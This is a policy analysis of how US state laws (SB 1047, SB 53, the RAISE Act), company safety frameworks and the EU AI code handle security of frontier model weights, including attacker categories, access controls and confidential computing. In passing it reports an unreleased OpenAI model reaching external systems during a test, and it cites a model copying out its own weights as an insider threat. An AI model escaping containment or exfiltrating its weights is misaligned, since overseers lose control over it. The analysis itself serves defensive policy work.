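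"Reasonable care" is still a vague standard, so SB 1047 would have let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison would have put pressure on a company that lagged behind its competitors, but less so if the whole industry had weak security.

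The bill also required each plan to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to review access "periodically" would probably have failed that test. SB 53 has no equivalent, and this omission may matter almost as much as the loss of the reasonableness standard, because a duty to comply with a framework is less useful when the commitments in it are vague.

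New York's first version set a similar standard through its definition of the required protocol. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, required a large developer to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. It defined the protocol as one that describes "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A developer whose document described unreasonable protections would therefore have had no valid protocol.

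Unlike SB 1047, this version let a company wait until just before deployment to have a protocol in place. The bill's definition of "deploy" excluded training, developing and evaluating a model, so a company could have trained and tested a model for months without a protocol, even though a thief could have stolen the weights during that time.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
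|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level of security | Reasonable protections | Plan must describe reasonable protections | None | None |
| Strongest attackers mentioned | Advanced persistent threats | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Detail about security | Enough for a third party to check compliance | No specific rule | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it |
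| Access to the unredacted plan | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | California: no express right. Illinois: yearly auditor | No express right |

In his veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, Governor Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models and applied strict rules to them even when they performed basic functions; he did not object to the cybersecurity clause. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency. SB 53 followed the report's recommendations. In a letter supporting SB 53, reproduced in the floor analysis, Anthropic welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

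New York did enact the reasonableness standard, but it may have been in force for only about a week. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Eight days later, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that replaced the act.

Under SB 1047, the lax company would probably have broken the law before it began training, because ordinary passwords and copying rights for 900 people are hard to defend as reasonable protection against a state attacker. The strict company would probably have broken it too, because it missed one review and the bill required developers to ensure that they implemented their plans "as written". Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, the lax company's document would probably not have qualified as a protocol, while the strict company could have argued that it had implemented its protocol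 despite the missed review.

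## What developers have published about weight security

The largest American developers have all published frameworks, but their promises about weights are hard to compare because they take such different forms. OpenAI lists its controls but does not name the outside attackers it expects to stop. Google names attackers and security levels but allows itself broad exceptions. Anthropic has one document for regulators and another that no law requires it to maintain.

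### Binding documents and voluntary ones

Companies began publishing frameworks for managing severe risks before any law required them. The twelve developers that published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Microsoft and Amazon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed weight security among the elements they share.

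SB 53 obliges a company to comply with its own framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, which covers how it protects weights. Anthropic says its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply with SB 53.

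OpenAI made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code, while the older *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Google appears to have kept a single document. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed that choice and called the separation unnecessary.

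Separating a voluntary policy from the compliance framework lets a company revise its more ambitious promises without changing those a state can enforce. It also gives the company a reason to promise less in the binding document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary one was "more comprehensive". A voluntary policy can still violate SB 53, which also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

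### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI devotes two pages of its framework to security. It says it protects model weights with encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Only authorized staff can reach the weights through an interface. The company screens employees and contractors, and it runs models in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", so data cannot ordinarily leave them.

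Some of these promises are specific enough that a breach would be clear. OpenAI's statement about encryption has no qualifier, so a single unencrypted copy of the weights would contradict it. The promise of approval by several people is weaker, because OpenAI gives it only as an example of an access control. If the company let one engineer copy the weights alone, an Attorney General could argue that it had dropped a control it claimed to use, and OpenAI could answer that it had relied on other controls. The promise of "regular review" of access rights is vague because it sets no interval.

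OpenAI also reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These claims are the easiest to verify because an outsider has to issue the certificate or audit report. But both are general schemes used throughout the software industry, and passing them does not establish that OpenAI could protect its weights against an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

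OpenAI's framework does not use the RAND scale. It sorts models into three tiers of risk but does not tie security controls to the tiers, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would guard the weights of a top-tier model more closely than those of a bottom-tier model. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

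### Google's levels and exceptions

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A model that substantially accelerated AI research would call for level 3, and one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost, level 4.

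Google gives reasons for these choices. It argues that the groups with the most to gain from using the model for weapons have few resources and probably could not steal it. It concedes that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it considers higher security not worth the "costs to innovation". The argument about weapons has a gap, because a skilled group could steal the weights and then publish them or sell them to less capable groups.

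Google also keeps discretion over which security measures it uses and whether a model must reach the recommended level. It adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND listed for them, and it introduces its own measures with "may include". A model can be developed further or deployed if its security reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One reason Google gives for judging a model's security adequate is that it matches the security of similar models.

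If a Google model reached the threshold for level 3 while Google and its closest rival both protected their weights at level 2+, Google could continue without breaking its framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Google argues that strong security has limited social value unless every leading developer adopts it. This is partly right, since guarding one model achieves less if a thief can steal an equivalent one elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, none would have to strengthen its security before the others did.

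### Anthropic's attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the clearest account of which attackers a company plans for. Once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, its weights had to meet the "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The standard required strong protection against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

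Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied its ASL-3 standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The controls included authorization by two people and limits on how fast data could leave the servers that held the weights. Because the weight files are so large, such a limit makes copying them slow. If a model took up 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte could leave each hour, copying it out would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which would give the company time to notice.

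The table compares the two current frameworks with Anthropic's 2025 standard, which belongs to a voluntary policy that the company has since rewritten.

| | OpenAI, governance framework | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, ASL-3 standard of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Insiders; no outside attackers | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at level 2+ | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state programmes |
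| Standard cited | ISO 27001 and related standards, SOC 2 | Goals of the RAND levels | Anthropic's own |
| Controls named | Encryption, approval by several people, logs, rate limits | Examples such as background checks and insider-risk teams | Two-person authorization, limits on outgoing data |
| Rises with capability | No stated link | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| Outside check | Certification and audits | Penetration tests; no outside assessor named | Plans for outside penetration testers |
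| Redactions | None marked | None marked in the security passages | Omits sensitive details |

OpenAI and Google did not need to redact their security passages, because the passages contain little that would help an intruder. SB 53's redaction rules apply only to what a company has written down, so a company can avoid them by writing in general terms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices. New York's stricter wording may force companies to write more.

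In October 2024 Anthropic published a more detailed list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would need a hardware device, a stated justification and a colleague's approval to get temporary access to weights. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for surveillance devices. It called these descriptions "non-binding", so nobody could have held it to them.

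The other four companies reveal less in their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an evidence sheet by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that Meta's framework has no fixed set of mitigations and that they depend on the model's capabilities and release plans. The sheet describes xAI's mitigations as "high level". Both companies have since updated their frameworks. Microsoft's and Amazon's policies are among the twelve that METR compared.

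### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The 2025 version was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under that promise, weak security for the weights could have stopped the company from training its next model.

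Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of the company's own safety goals and reports on risk. The notes on AI Safety Levels have moved to an appendix, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the change a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urges Anthropic to reverse it.

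The main effect on weight security is that a shortfall no longer automatically obliges Anthropic to stop. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause when the policy does not require it to, which leaves more of the decision to its own judgement. Anthropic's change log lists no removal of existing security controls. The roadmap is also easier to change than the old requirements. In April the company announced that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals, and it then replaced one of them with more detailed goals.

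When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law did not prevent Anthropic from changing its pause commitment two months later, because that commitment was part of its voluntary policy. Anthropic did announce the change and publish its reasoning, but its log has no marked-up comparison with the previous version, though it has them for the three updates that followed.

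Under later versions, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external review of the risk reports since 29 April. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions that depend on competitors. Its reviewers argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

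During the same period, Google raised the security level it recommends for models open to dangerous misuse from SL2 in earlier versions of its framework to 2+ in version 3.1. Google says the added measures are meant to counter insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it widened the exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the revision as "minor" in its log, but the standard no longer covered some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

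According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems because an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal test. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

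In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests would be of lower quality. That reason is plausible, and the lapse did not concern weights, but SB 53's penalties give developers more reason to loosen deadlines in this way.

### Independent scores

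Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed comparison in work done at the research organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

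Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because of the standard, which the researchers call aspirational. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June. Only four of those indicators concern safety frameworks, and they produce a separate grade. The index found that frameworks had become fuller as legal deadlines approached but had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

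| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, risk treatment | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D |

Neither set of scores in the table measures weight security separately. The closest measure is the risk treatment column, which combines protection against theft with safeguards against misuse and other measures. Microsoft ranks third of the twelve companies in that column despite a middling overall score. The two studies also differ on Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher because its commitments are more explicit, and marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

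These scores need some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third overall, as the researchers disclose. Their scores for Anthropic also predate the February 2026 rewrite. Anyone reassessing the companies would have to choose whether to score the compliance frameworks, which states can enforce, or the voluntary policies, which may contain more.

### Text and practice

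A published framework records what a company has promised but does not prove that the company keeps its weights secure. Stelling and colleagues point out that their method would underrate a company with strong security and a short document, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They also scored whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to distinguish publishing a safety framework from implementing it. It listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented and OpenAI's as in progress. The extent of implementation was unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta. But the ratings for Anthropic and xAI relied on the companies' own survey answers. xAI's rating is also less meaningful than it seems, because its framework scored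 only 5% on risk treatment and a framework with few requirements is easy to implement.

In its framework, OpenAI promises isolated environments with restricted network access "by default", yet in August a model under test reached external systems. The test may have run under an exception to the default, in which case OpenAI's statement was accurate, or the isolation may have failed. The published text does not describe the exceptions or who approves them, so readers cannot tell from it which happened.

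## The duty to meet a security goal under EU law

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires adequate protection for any model with systemic risk, but it does not define "adequate". The American statutes, by contrast, allow a company to have weak security if it describes that security accurately. Under the EU code, each signatory decides which attackers it intends to stop, subject to a minimum, and explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. A March 2025 draft of the code went further and made level SL3 on the RAND scale the minimum.

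### What the Act means by "adequate"

Recital 115 mentions model weights, which Article 55(1)(d) does not. Recitals explain a law's provisions and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. Recital 115 lists the dangers that a provider should consider: accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets by means "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

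Whether security is adequate depends on the model. A model that could find unknown flaws in power station software needs stronger protection than one that could not. Compliance depends on the level of protection, not on whether anyone steals the weights. A provider could have adequate security and still lose its weights to an exceptionally skilled attacker. Leaving the weights on an open server would be a breach even if nobody found them.

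Providers that have not signed the code have little more than these two passages to go on. Signatories have a procedure to follow.

### From a standard to a procedure

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that covers weight security, protection is "adequate" if it keeps the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". A separate commitment covers the circumvention of safety measures, such as tricking a model into giving dangerous answers.

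A signatory might be developing a model that it expects to become very good at cyberattacks. In that case, Commitment 4 requires the signatory to divide that risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and to justify how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework must describe the security it would need at each tier. Under Measure 6.1, the signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security is meant to stop, taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities. Measure 6.2 requires the signatory to put appropriate protections in place to meet that goal, although it may phase them in as the model becomes more capable.

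Finally, the company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case its protections fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not develop the model further, offer it to customers or use it until it has fixed the problem. Weak security could therefore oblige a signatory to stop developing a model, even before launch. As written, this resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

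However, the signatory itself decides whether its security is too weak. In a commentary on the code, the research centre CSET (2025) points out that providers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that setting the criteria in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance as a launch approaches. This is only partly true, because a signatory can revise its framework. It would have to record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so it could not loosen its criteria secretly.

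Some of the remedies in Commitment 4 work better against misuse than against theft. Withdrawing a model from the market stops customers from misusing it, but the weights remain on the company's servers, where a thief could still copy them. To reduce the risk of theft, the company would have to improve its security or delete the weights.

### The attackers that every goal must cover

A signatory cannot freely choose which attackers its Security Goal covers. Measure 6.1 requires a goal "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and under the code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum required. A goal that covered only amateur hackers would therefore not be valid.

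The code defines non-state external threats as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation.

The code's minimum set of attackers is close to the OC3 category in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). OC3 covers attackers that a system at SL3 can probably stop, including world-renowned criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND put outsiders and insiders in the same category because defending against them takes a similar investment, even though the necessary measures overlap only partly. The code defines the two groups separately but also requires signatories to plan for both.

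The definition has some odd limits. It covers a gang that spends EUR 900,000 over four months but not one that spends EUR 3 million. It also excludes a gang that left a backdoor in the company's network during an earlier attack, because that gang already has access. A signatory would have to plan for these excluded gangs only as "other expected threat actors".

The comparison with ten professionals seems to concern ability rather than the number of people, so three people directing capable AI agents could qualify. As AI improves at hacking, more groups will be able to mount an attack of this strength, and EUR 1 million will buy a more dangerous attack. The minimum could therefore become harder to meet even if the text stays the same.

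Insider threats are hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The code's examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies out its own weights. Accidental leaks also count, so a signatory must plan for an engineer mistakenly uploading the weights to a public folder.

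The AI insider can be a model other than the one whose weights the company is protecting. The glossary extends the term "AI model" to models without systemic risk, so a coding assistant from another company would count if it had access to the servers.

Including senior managers makes the requirement more demanding. If two people must approve every copy of the weights, the rule gives little protection when one is the other's boss. The definition also has no exception for sophisticated insiders or for those working for a state. From May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded both groups, so a signatory that adopted it unchanged as its Security Goal would probably not have met the requirement.

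### How the drafts set and dropped SL3

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code in four published versions. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, set no fixed level of security. Signatories would have described protections proportional to the risk, and the experts asked the public which cybersecurity standards should apply.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that signatories protect unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged signatories that expected state attackers to aim for SL4 or above. The drafting experts said they had specified a level because respondents wanted more concrete measures, and that they expected comments on their choice.

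The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required security that would meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It required at least SL4, or an equivalent, if a signatory reasonably foresaw attacks by groups in RAND's OC4 category, which consists mainly of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.

The change from "benchmark" to "goal" gave companies more freedom. In RAND's framework, each security level has a goal, which is to stop a certain class of attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the measures probably needed to do so. The SL3 benchmark includes two independent layers of security and tests by an elite outside team. The second draft also had its own long list of required measures, which the third draft turned into examples. The experts said they did this in response to feedback that the measures were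 too prescriptive, and called the new approach "outcome-based".

| Version | Non-state attackers and insiders | State attackers | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Security proportional to risk, with no fixed level | No specific rule | Examples |
| Second draft, December 2024 | In line with the SL3 benchmark | SL4 or above encouraged if expected | Required list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least the SL3 goal or equivalent | At least SL4 or equivalent if reasonably foreseen | Examples |
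| Final code, July 2025 | Security Goal must cover both, with no fixed level | Only as "other expected threat actors" | Required list, with alternatives allowed |

The final version dropped both SL3 and the rule on SL4. It mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance that a signatory might compare its security with. The experts had explained their main changes in the second and third drafts, but the final text has no such notes. Its chairs and vice-chairs published a statement with it that refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not mention SL3.

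One possible reason is that RAND never meant its levels to serve as law. Nevo and colleagues wrote that their benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and would probably need correction over time. A fixed minimum of SL3 might also have been hard for companies to meet, since by one estimate most leading developers were only just finishing SL2. Both explanations are plausible, but the experts confirmed neither.

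RAND had also given a reason to keep fixed levels. Many general cybersecurity frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, which RAND warned can lead to "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. This may be acceptable when a company mainly risks its own money, but it is a bigger problem when a theft could harm others.

The final code avoids some of this problem because the attackers that every signatory must include are so close to those of SL3. A signatory that included only outside criminals and insiders would still have a goal similar to the third draft's. But it is less clear how reliably its security has to stop them. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas the Security Goal is a statement of which attackers the protections "are intended to protect against". More importantly, the final code no longer has the explicit rule on states.

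### Whether signatories must plan for state attackers

The final code never says that a Security Goal must include states. Whether it must depends on the phrase "other expected threat actors".

On a narrow reading, each signatory decides which further attackers it expects, and one that expects no state attack can leave states out. The drafting history supports this reading, because the experts had a specific rule on state attackers in March and removed it by July. There is also a practical reason to read it this way. A signatory has to meet the goal it sets, and companies may not yet be able to stop the best-resourced states. If they can't, a company that included those states in its goal would be admitting that it had missed it.

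On a broad reading, a signatory must include any attacker that it has good reason to expect. After non-state outsiders and insiders, states are the most obvious remaining attackers, so the phrase would add little if it excluded them. The code also says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and Measure 6.1 requires signatories to consider their models' capabilities. A model that is very good at cyberattacks is an obvious target for an intelligence agency. Google's framework says that states might want such a model, so Google could hardly claim that it expects no state to try to get one.

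The broad reading fits the text better, at least for the leading developers. The experts' removal of the SL4 rule shows that they no longer wanted to prescribe a level of protection against states, but it doesn't show that companies may ignore attackers they expect.

Even under the broad reading, it is unclear which state operations a company must plan for. RAND distinguishes the standard operations of leading institutions, which the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, from the top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. A company could reasonably expect to face standard operations but not top-priority ones. It might therefore include the former in its Security Goal and exclude the latter.

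A signatory that leaves states out of its security goal must still assess the risk of theft by states, because the code requires the risk from "model theft" to be acceptable, whoever the thief is. A signatory that ignored states would have to explain why a state that stole its model would pose little additional risk. It might argue that powerful states already have similar capabilities, but that argument would be less convincing for a weaker state or one that might pass the weights on.

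Under either reading, a signatory has to plan for an employee who secretly works for a foreign government. The compulsory minimum covers external threats only from non-state actors, but the code's definition of insider threats has no such limit.

### What the AI Office learns

Signatories must describe their Security Goal in a Model Report so that the AI Office can judge it. They prepare this report before placing a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also describe all the security measures in place, explain how they meet the goal, and state how far they align with relevant standards or guidance. Signatories that have replaced a listed measure with an alternative must justify the alternative. Measure 7.4 also requires them to include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

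This gives the AI Office far more information than the American statutes give a state attorney general, who has no express right to an unredacted framework in California or New York. Measure 7.7 allows redactions in the Model Report only if national security laws that apply to the signatory require them. That exception could still matter when the attacker is a nation-state. If a US intelligence agency gave a developer classified information about a planned theft, American law might prevent the developer from telling the AI Office why it chose its Security Goal.

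The public learns much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove details that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. OpenAI's published framework, which also serves as its summary under the code, names no outside attackers, but its Security Goal may still include them.

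The timing of the Model Report is also better suited to addressing misuse than theft. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but by then the weights may have existed for months. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim report must justify why the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to describe the Security Goal or the measures that meet it. The AI Office might therefore not receive that description until three weeks after launch.

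Before launch, the AI Office has to rely mainly on the signatory's framework, which describes its security only at a high level. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. A signatory then has four weeks to approve its framework and another five business days to share it, unredacted, with the AI Office. A signatory that used all the time allowed would deliver the framework about seven weeks after learning that the model would qualify.

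After launch, signatories must update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. They must also update it if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code gives a near miss as an example, so a failed attempt to steal the weights could require a company to reconsider its Security Goal.

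## The security measures listed in the EU code

After naming the attackers it intends to stop, a signatory must put protections in place. Appendix 4 of the EU code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists 25 protections as a starting point. Careful technology companies already use most of them. A few are still costly or experimental for the largest models, especially shielding the weights while a model is running and capping how much data can leave its servers. In most areas the list is less demanding than RAND's recommendations for SL3, although it includes two measures that RAND reserved for SL4.

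### Objectives, measures and substitutes

Each entry pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. One objective is accountability for every stored copy of the weights, and its measure is a secure internal register. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed measure, perhaps because its computer systems work differently, as long as the substitute achieves the same objective. The signatory must then justify the substitute in its Model Report.

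Some substitutions are easy to defend. The code calls for a check of access permissions at least every six months. Permissions that expire automatically after eight hours are a stronger control, so the AI Office would have little reason to object to them. A company would find it harder to justify leaving out trusted hardware on the ground that it owns its data centre. The objective is to prevent unauthorized access to the weights during use, and a dishonest administrator could still read them from the machine's memory. The company would need another way to prevent this, such as never letting one person log in to those machines alone.

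Seven of the 25 objectives require "prevention", while eight require only the "reduction" of a risk. No measure prevents every unauthorized copy. A signatory that adopts the listed measure can presumably rely on the drafters' judgement that it is good enough, but one that chooses a substitute has to show that it achieves prevention. This gives companies a reason to use the listed measures even when they have a better alternative. However, one of the code's recitals calls for recognition of alternative methods that achieve equal or better security more efficiently.

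The listed measures are only a minimum, because a signatory must still meet its Security Goal.

### Staging and "as appropriate"

Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A company could start a training run with encryption and restricted access, then add trusted hardware before the model becomes dangerous. This is sensible because an early checkpoint is worth little to a thief. But the company has to predict when the dangerous capabilities will arrive, and it can't change its hardware quickly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. If a company waits for its tests to reveal a dangerous capability, its machines may not support the protection it needs by then.

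The words "as appropriate" appear in five entries, which cover encryption, trusted hardware, outside reviews, red-teaming (staged attacks by friendly experts) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The qualifier applies to the measure and not to the objective, so a signatory that considers trusted hardware inappropriate must still prevent unauthorized access to weights in use.

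The recitals also limit this discretion. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under another recital, measures should be proportionate to the risk, which helps a company with a weaker model more than a leading developer.

A signatory that skips a listed measure it considers inappropriate might argue that it has not deviated from the list and so owes no justification. The AI Office would probably still notice the omission when it read the Model Report.

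Under the entry on encryption, signatories are to "always" encrypt the weights "as appropriate", which is close to a contradiction. The entry probably means that encryption is compulsory and that "as appropriate" leaves signatories some choice about how to do it.

### From the training cluster to the serving machine

Suppose a company has just trained a model and wants to run it on a machine in another data centre. The weights are in a 2-terabyte file in the company's training cluster. (In practice, weights are usually spread over many files.)

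Appendix 4.1 lists ordinary precautions for keeping thieves out of the company's network: multi-factor login, strong passwords, a ban on sharing accounts, a separate network for guests, email filters against phishing, rules on memory sticks and regular software updates. It also calls for 802.1x, a standard that makes a device identify itself before it can connect, and for a "zero trust" design, in which systems check every request, even from inside the network. RAND assigned nearly all of these measures to SL1 and SL2. The code sets no deadline for installing updates, whereas RAND's SL3 allows two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems.

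Next, the company enters the file in its register, which must cover every device and location that stores weights, including backups and checkpoints. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A registered laptop with proper encryption could comply with the code, although RAND had already ruled out laptops at SL2.

The company must also control access to every device that holds the file and raise an alert if someone copies it to an unmanaged device, such as an employee's own hard drive. Copying 2 terabytes over a fast connection inside a data centre can take only minutes, so the alert may come too late, and the company has to rely mainly on the access controls. An engineer who copied the file to another of the company's own machines also wouldn't trigger the alert.

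Before sending the file to the other data centre, the company encrypts it with at least 256-bit security. An attacker trying to guess the key would face 2^256 possibilities (about 10^77), too many for any computer to try. Stealing the key is much easier, so the code has signatories keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them separately from the computer's main software.

This is a slightly odd choice for a large developer, because such a chip belongs to one computer and a popular model runs on many. A central key service may be more practical. RAND accepts one at SL2, but under the code the company would have to justify it as a substitute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further than the code or RAND's SL2 and calls for storing keys inside the AI chip itself, where the host computer cannot reach them.

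When the file arrives, the serving machine may decrypt it only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Someone who removes a disk from the machine would get only the encrypted file.

### Protecting the weights while the model runs

A machine has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can then read them. Appendix 4.2 lists confidential computing as a protection against this. The hardware creates a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It also produces a signed record of the software inside, which the company can check before sending the key for the weights. This check is called attestation.

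Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program can output the weights, the sealed area does not protect them. RAND therefore recommended that the area run only audited software that outputs only the model's answers. The EU code does not explicitly state this condition.

In 2024, RAND considered confidential computing on AI chips too immature for production and placed it at SL4, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. Researchers have since found that using it to serve customers causes a fairly small loss of performance. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in output on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss, but with the protection on, the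 larger of its two models could reach full capacity at fewer simultaneous requests.

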